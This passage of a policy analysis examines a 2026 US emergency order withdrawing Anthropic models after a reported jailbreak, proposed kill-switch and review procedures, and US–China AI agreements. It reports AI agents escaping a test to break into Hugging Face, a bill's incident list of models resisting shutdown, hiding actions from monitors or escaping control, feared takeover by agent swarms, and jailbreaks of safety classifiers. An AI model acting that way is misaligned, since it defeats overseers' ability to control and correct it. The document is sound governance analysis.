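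Mere access is the weakest basis, though the letter seems to depend on it. The Harvard essay notes that in 2016 Commerce said potential access to technology is not a release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories use their access to distil American models, but the essay argues that the treatment of object code undercuts this reply. That is slightly generous to Anthropic, since distillation appears to have worked for Chinese developers on a large scale. Even so, the danger of distillation would justify limits on mass querying rather than on a foreign hospital that asks a few questions a day.

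In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because many members doubted that existing law covered it. Rozenshtein calls the order's legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain.

Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software on Anthropic's models, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond every law that could support it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI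 Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on Legion's claims, so the same legal questions will come up if Commerce sends another letter.

### What defenders, allies and customers lost

Nineteen days is about 9 to 16 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the order risked wasting the chance this lead gave to harden American networks. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter by 16 June. In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the head of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, said the policy restricted defenders but not attackers.

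The letter says that other models could do what Fable did, but also that the order took the best models away from defenders. Both can be true if Fable was better at other work, but defenders lost little wherever the substitutes were good. In any case, Anthropic's description of Fable's classifiers says they were meant to block penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of industrial control systems, so a utility could not have relied on Fable to test a pump controller even on 11 June.

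Losing Mythos 5 probably did more harm than losing Fable. Vetted partners had Mythos because it would do this work. Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards, which withdrawing Mythos did not fix. Only the reported worry about unauthorised access could justify withdrawing Mythos too, and officials could have addressed that by asking Anthropic to check or suspend particular partners. Partners on Lutnick's list waited two weeks to get it back, and the rest waited longer.

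Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, and they had further reason to feel exposed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. An ally will probably want a second supplier if its banks can lose their security tools on a Friday evening because of a dispute it has no part in.

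Legion told the court that losing Fable was making it less viable as a business. Other customers had to think about compliance, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of people using their AI tools.

It is much harder to say how many customers left. Rasser warns that every unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards cheaper Chinese models, but he gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published any for June. Many users could have fallen back on Opus 4.8 or moved to OpenAI, so even a large drop in Anthropic's business might not have sent any customers to foreign suppliers. Companies that pass customers' requests to many models could help by publishing the share that went to Chinese ones before, during and after the 19 days. Those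 figures would still miss customers who stayed in June but later signed a contract with a back-up supplier.

### Whether the government overreacted

The absence of a disaster in June doesn't show that the order was unnecessary, because the order might have prevented one. The government has also not published its evidence. But the decision has to be judged on what officials knew at the time, which changed over the 19 days.

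Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious jailbreak would cause an average of $200 million of damage for each day the model stayed available, and that a worldwide shutdown costs $20 million a day. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 10 percent. An official who hears about the jailbreak on 12 June from a company as capable as Amazon might put the chance at 15 percent. Shutting the model down for three days would cost $60 million and prevent an average of $90 million of damage, so the order could be a reasonable precaution. If tests by 15 June show that weaker models can do the same things, the chance might fall to 1 percent. Keeping the model shut down for another 16 days could then be an overreaction, because it would cost $320 million and prevent an average of only $32 million of damage.

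The order was broader than the reported problem. It covered a model whose safeguards nobody had complained about, and it sorted users by nationality, which is almost useless for telling whether someone is misusing a model.

Some people suspect a worse motive than haste. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable skills. In the lawsuit over the Pentagon's actions, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying those actions "slim". That ruling is about a different decision, so it can't establish why Commerce acted in June. But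 even a government with good motives will find such suspicions hard to dispel if it publishes neither its evidence nor its criteria.

### A procedure for the next report

Officials should start by verifying the report. Government testers would reproduce the result on the live model, then try to extend it to the requests that the safeguards most need to block. Trying to extend it would have addressed the government's real worry, that worse jailbreaks would follow. Rasser proposes 72 hours for such a check, so it would have ended on the evening of Monday 15 June. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could have spent the weekend searching three days of requests for anyone else using the method.

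People who find flaws in a model also need somewhere to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* finds that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also sells competing models. A report from a company in that position may well be right, but officials should check it before acting on it.

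The testers would then try the same tasks on other available models, with the same tools and budget. Given the facts in June, they would have found no capability gain from the behaviour in the report. They would also have found that a Chinese model, which no American order could withdraw, could do the same.

Next, officials would choose the narrowest remedy that deals with what the testers confirmed. Rasser sets out four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak calls for a patch and monitoring, moderate misuse calls for narrower access and more logging, and a dangerous capability with weak safeguards calls for temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat justifies an emergency order. The June case would have ended at the lowest level, with a new classifier and no shutdown. If officials had wanted protection during the tests, they could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's security requests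 to Opus 4.8 for three days. That would have annoyed security staff but not affected other customers.

Any order should expire unless officials renew it. The Atlantic Council suggests a 30-day limit, but that would have made no difference in June, because the order would have run until 12 July. A better rule would end an order after seven days unless testers had confirmed the danger, in which case it could last up to 30. Fable would then have come back on 19 June, 12 days earlier than it did.

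Finally, the developer and its customers need a way to appeal, which requires written reasons for the withdrawal. Anthropic could hardly have contested a letter that didn't describe the problem.

This procedure would be too slow if attackers were already using a model to shut down hospitals. In that case, officials should restrict the model first and verify within hours. Evidence of ongoing harm justifies reversing the order, but nobody reported any in June.

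### A scale, an agency and a kill switch

Several proposals would supply parts of this procedure. The table applies them to June.

| Proposal | What starts it | Deadline for officials | How an order ends | Likely result in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's severity scale | A reported jailbreak | None | It creates no orders | Lowest score |
| Rasser's agency | A credible, acute threat | 72 hours for a first review, 30 days for a written finding | It lapses if officials miss a deadline | A patch and monitoring |
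| Atlantic Council's rules | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | 48 hours to inform Congress | After 30 days, without new evidence | Probably no order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | 5 days to answer a company's petition | No automatic end | No order |

Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and discoverability add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0.

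Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing abilities is the right way to decide whether withdrawing one model would help, but it is a poor measure of overall danger because scores will fall as free models improve, even while attacks become more common.

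The obvious objection is that AI companies wrote this scale to grade their own failures, and the June jailbreak gets the lowest possible score on it. Stopping at zero also ignores what a minor jailbreak may reveal about a weakness in the safeguards. The CNAS scale is a useful check because it comes from outside the industry and has no such cut-off. It rates a jailbreak by how widely it works, whether it lasts through long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could reproduce it. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. That seems better than leaving it to developers, provided that the developers can see and dispute the result.

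Rasser's proposed agency would build on CAISI but have a legal mandate, fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. Critics expect companies to capture it or politicians to interfere with it. He answers that the June process was already worse, because the outcome depended on which chief executive could reach which cabinet secretary. This is a persuasive criticism of the June process, but a permanent agency can develop loyalties that a one-off process can't. Funding may be the harder problem. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. If the agency were short of staff, it could miss a deadline, and under Rasser's rule its order would then lapse and a dangerous model could go back on sale.

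A new agency would also achieve little if Commerce could still bypass it with a letter. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that Congress should hold export directives to the same standards as other AI rules. Otherwise, an impatient official would use whichever power had the fewest conditions.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to keep the ability to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or escaping control, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A researcher's report of a jailbreak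 would not fit any of these categories.

The bill may not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, although that break-in added urgency to it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents involved had escaped from a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but Congress could settle the question by counting any harm outside the developer's own systems as an incident. Such definitions can take a long time to agree on after a law passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law from 2022.

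The bill's appeal process also favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, though the company can still go to a federal appeals court. Officials therefore have little reason to hurry. Under Rasser's proposal, delay works against the government instead, which is safer for customers but riskier in a real emergency. A compromise would keep an order in force past a missed deadline only if testers had already confirmed the danger.

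Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when this is justified. The Lieu bill specifies who decides but is vaguer about what to shut off, and calls only for action proportionate to the incident. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warns that the switch itself is dangerous. This concern has some merit, because a hospital or power company that runs its defences on a model could suffer badly if the model stopped without warning. The bill directs officials writing its rules to consider that risk and the option of moving users to a back-up or an earlier version. It would be better to require a tested back-up for critical infrastructure before anyone uses the switch.

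Emergency withdrawal depends on the developer obeying. Anthropic shut its models down within hours, but a company that refused, or that had lost control of its system, would be much harder to stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, and that back-up power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. An order also cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If attackers already have a dangerous jailbreak or a capable new model, the government can do more good by helping the likely targets to patch their systems, which CNAS also recommends.

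## Getting rivals to accept comparable limits

A government that can switch off its own companies' models can't switch off models built abroad. If rivals followed a comparable rule, attackers and customers would have fewer alternatives, which would make stricter limits at home more practical.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its licensing rule prevented $150 million of losses a month, not counting displacement, and cost $60 million. Suppose a stricter version would prevent $200 million and cost $90 million. If a country acts alone, displacement is 30 percent under the original rule and 60 percent under the stricter one. If rivals adopt the same limits, it falls to 10 percent under both.

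| Invented net gain, in millions of dollars a month | Acting alone | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rule | 45 | 75 |
| Strict rule | −10 | 90 |

The strict rule is the better choice for a country only if its rivals adopt it too. If a rival signs and then cheats, the strict rule costs the country $10 million a month, the same as with no agreement. With these numbers, a country should choose the strict rule only if it thinks the rival is at least 79 percent likely to keep its word. Few governments would trust a rival that much without some way to check that it is complying.

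### Koonin's case against a broad treaty

Koonin thinks governments can enforce rules at home on how people use AI, but that no country can make the rest of the world follow rules on developing it.

One obstacle is verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and account for uranium. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a country that vaccinates its own people against a rare disease may reveal a weapons programme. Koonin considers AI harder to verify than either. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. AI also weakens the checks on biological weapons, because it may design sequences that the screening doesn't recognise.

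Out of self-interest, countries keep agreements while they give up little by complying and break them when they would have to give up more. Koonin's main example is climate policy, where governments have signed a series of treaties and mostly missed the targets. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the technology improved. He also expects the burden to be unequal, because outsiders could see whether an open society was complying but would have to take an authoritarian government's word for it.

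His third problem is that AI is so useful. Most countries gave up little they wanted when they renounced nuclear weapons. Slowing AI would slow progress on cancer diagnosis, crop yields and weather forecasts, so doctors and farmers would oppose it along with the technology companies.

Koonin would have American laboratories keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and accidents. A government body would read these records in confidence and could demand fixes, much as bank examiners do. He would also fund research into what happens inside models, partly because it might make later agreements easier to check. He would seek only narrow international agreements, such as ones against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

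### What inspectors could see

Koonin's claim that AI development has no "unique observable footprint" is too strong for the largest training runs. His example is a model with 70 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The table gives rough figures for three 90-day runs, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Run | Calculations | Chips | Power |
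|---|---|---|---|
| Large model at California's threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts |
| Post-training with 1 percent of the first run's computation | 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The first run uses about as much electricity as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can detect a building of that size and its cooling equipment, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses. The chips can also be traced. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a separate paper from Koonin's institution, lists the small number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines among the main constraints on the AI race. An international register of large clusters therefore seems feasible, although smuggled chips and China's own chip production would leave gaps in it.

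Koonin is right that satellite images can't show what the chips are computing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that accounted for those snapshots, and inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large untracked cluster. The scheme is still mostly a research programme, because it would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and had years to tamper with them.

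Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors checked what came out and didn't need to learn how the plant worked. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips and measure power use without seeing any model weights.

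The last row of the table shows the harder problem for a cyber rule. Post-training can add a lot of hacking skill, and 320 chips would fit in an ordinary server room, where inspectors could easily miss them.

Rules on release are much easier to check. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any government can download and test them, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign testers can also open an account for a hosted model and try to get past its safeguards. If governments agreed that nobody would publish weights that scored above a set level on an agreed test, a violation would probably come to light within days. Someone could still cheat by weakening a model in a way that users could reverse, or by arranging for the weights to "leak", and state hackers could still use a secret model. But the rule would cover the models that ordinary criminals use.

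The same distinction weakens Koonin's other two arguments. A country can keep hacking tools off the internet or disconnect its test networks without giving up better cancer diagnosis. His rule that countries comply when compliance is cheap also explains some successes, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which worked largely because industry found affordable substitutes. He concedes that efforts against nuclear proliferation slowed it, and even a few months' delay would help people repairing software.

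His narrow agreements do better on self-interest and lost benefits than on verification. Designing a pathogen on a computer is no more visible than any other use of AI, so inspectors would still depend on catching the order for DNA.

### Arms control or a coalition

Ferguson, a historian, goes much further and recommends a détente based on AI arms control. He argues that an American lead in AI is dangerous because China's leaders may fear a crippling cyberattack and act first, perhaps by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He notes that the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits during the Cold War until they had caught up, whereas China needs limits now because it is behind.

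That comparison also weakens his argument. Moscow refused limits because they would have kept it in an inferior position, and Beijing has the same reason to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), starts from the point that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why both countries are spending so much on it.

In June, Ferguson proposed that the United States and China use their joint dominance to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. Five months later anyone could download such a model, so that part of his plan is out of date. The two governments could still apply the idea to the next generation, such as the models that solved Zero Energy, if they agreed before a Chinese company published an equivalent.

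In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, prefer a defensive coalition led by the United States. Koonin quotes their view that "past arms control precedents are not a very good template for this problem". The Hoover Institution's summary describes three circles of cooperation: the coalition's core members, the countries or companies that produce AI, and everyone else worried about it. Governments would work closely with private companies and develop their own ability to test open-weight models before release.

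The great advantage of this plan is that it still works if a rival cheats, but it does less than a treaty would to reduce the number of dangerous models. A Chinese laboratory also has no duty to give Western testers its weights in advance, so the coalition might often have to start testing on the day attackers get the model. A government can pursue both approaches, and would be unwise to give up the coalition's defences in exchange for a treaty.

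### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had agreed on very little about AI before 2026. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed, but during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 both sides said they would reopen them, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

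On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't define an incident. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

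Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

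The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). They didn't settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and analysts thought new American chip curbs would test the relationship (CNA, 2026, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). A fourth meeting is due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

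None of this limits what either country may build or release. The exchange on testing is probably the most useful item, since any later limit would need a test that both sides trust.

China's domestic rules only partly address the problem. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require the security review that delayed ERNIE Bot, but they deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public. They also exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public inside China, which seems to leave a gap for a company that publishes model weights for users abroad. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks.

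China has a stricter rule for the flaws that such models find. Since September 2021, companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rule also forbids sharing details of undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found thousands of flaws, the state could therefore receive a list of them before users had patches.

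It is unclear whether officials asked Z.ai to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights or Moonshot to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they did, Beijing may be closer to a rule on publishing weights than its written law suggests.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a devoted collective. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

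Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Like Koonin, he takes the idea from bank supervision. The evaluators would help monitor small training runs that satellites can't see. Amodei also proposes that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

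OpenAI's plan would require safety cases before training continues. It depends more on evidence than on speed, so a laboratory with good evidence could move quickly. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would then need a measure of growth, perhaps the length of the tasks a model can complete. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing while its engineers used a better one. Embedded evaluators might notice this from the computing bills. Testing the best models is also difficult, and AISI has already had trouble finding tasks hard enough to measure them.

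If only American companies slowed down, they would soon lose their lead. If they halved their speed while a rival six months behind continued at full speed, the rival would catch up after a year. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If such a level is 12 months away for the Americans at full speed, halving their speed would gain them the extra year, but the rival would reach that level after 18 months, six months before they did.

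A rival that relied on copying American models would slow down too. Amodei would also keep the export controls on chips, which should lengthen the American lead. In May, according to Ferguson, Amodei's company set a target lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow two to four years at half speed. The present lead of four to seven months would allow only 8 to 14 months.

Export controls make Chinese agreement less likely. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that a joint slowdown, combined with limits on the chips China can buy, would keep China in second place permanently.

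Many critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit would protect whoever was ahead when it began. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, written before the essays, similarly accused Anthropic of using the threat from China to justify rules that would entrench its position. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which shows that it appeals to companies other than the leader, but all three would gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

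Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone else set the limit. It doesn't make him wrong, though, and his company takes on some risk by letting outsiders into its laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains instead that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Competition law is a more practical obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and companies that promise each other to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by agreeing to stop. AI companies would have a better motive, but a court might not accept safety as a defence. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would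 need government support. Ferguson's proposed agreement between companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public would carry the same legal risk. Congress could grant an exemption or, more simply, impose the limit itself, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement.

Neither solution would bind China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause depends on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part.

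### Smaller steps

Several less ambitious agreements would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a speed limit.

| Step | What compliance looks like | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Allies accept each other's tests | Each country publishes its test conditions and honours its partners' results | One country passes models that others fail on a repeat test |
| Access for countries without frontier developers | Vetted defenders get a model on the agreed date and keep it during political disputes | Unexplained delays and cut-offs, or attacks from a partner's account |
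| Shared incident reports | A steady flow of alerts, most of them minor | Victims or journalists reveal incidents first |
| A ban on attacking certain infrastructure | Governments stay out of those systems and help to trace attacks | Investigators find intruders, or a government refuses to help |

Accepting allies' tests would mainly save time. If five countries each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the developer would wait five months, roughly the whole current lead. If the countries accepted each other's results, the developer would wait one month. Developers might then take their models to the most lenient country, so partners should repeat some tests at random. If they repeated a fifth of the tests, a country that had wrongly passed five models would have a 67 percent chance of being caught.

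Countries without frontier developers have less to bargain with. Chatham House says they can either align with the United States or China and hope for access in return, or negotiate as a group. It prefers the second option, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days after it published this warning, Washington's order cut off Anthropic's foreign partners. A group can offer companies a large market and a more stable internet. Its members could also adopt the same security rules as American partners in return for a promise of continued access. Those rules would also reduce the risk of leaks.

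The Toda Peace Institute thinks that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. It wants a United Nations process on verification in which the countries most exposed to cyber and biological attacks help to set the standards. It also wants a body with broad legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems, but Trump's opposition to global rules makes such a body unlikely soon. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host emergency back channels, which would need much less agreement.

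If a swarm like July's broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. A prompt message through the incident channel, with logs to support it, could prevent retaliation, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides should agree on a deadline for replies and send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow did on their Cold War hotline. They should probably leave unpatched flaws out of the alerts, because intelligence agencies in both countries collect such flaws.

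A ban on attacking infrastructure has already failed once. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not deliberately damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December hackers cut off power in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in US infrastructure networks to prepare for a possible conflict, which China denied.

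A narrower ban would have a better chance. Koonin's suggestion of nuclear command systems is a sensible start, because an intruder there could look like the first move in a nuclear attack, which neither side wants. Even then, each government could search only its own networks, and it is hard to tell who sent an intruder when criminals and spies use the same free models. The ban should therefore include a duty to help trace attacks. If governments had to answer requests for help within three days, the victim would soon know whether the other side had met that duty.
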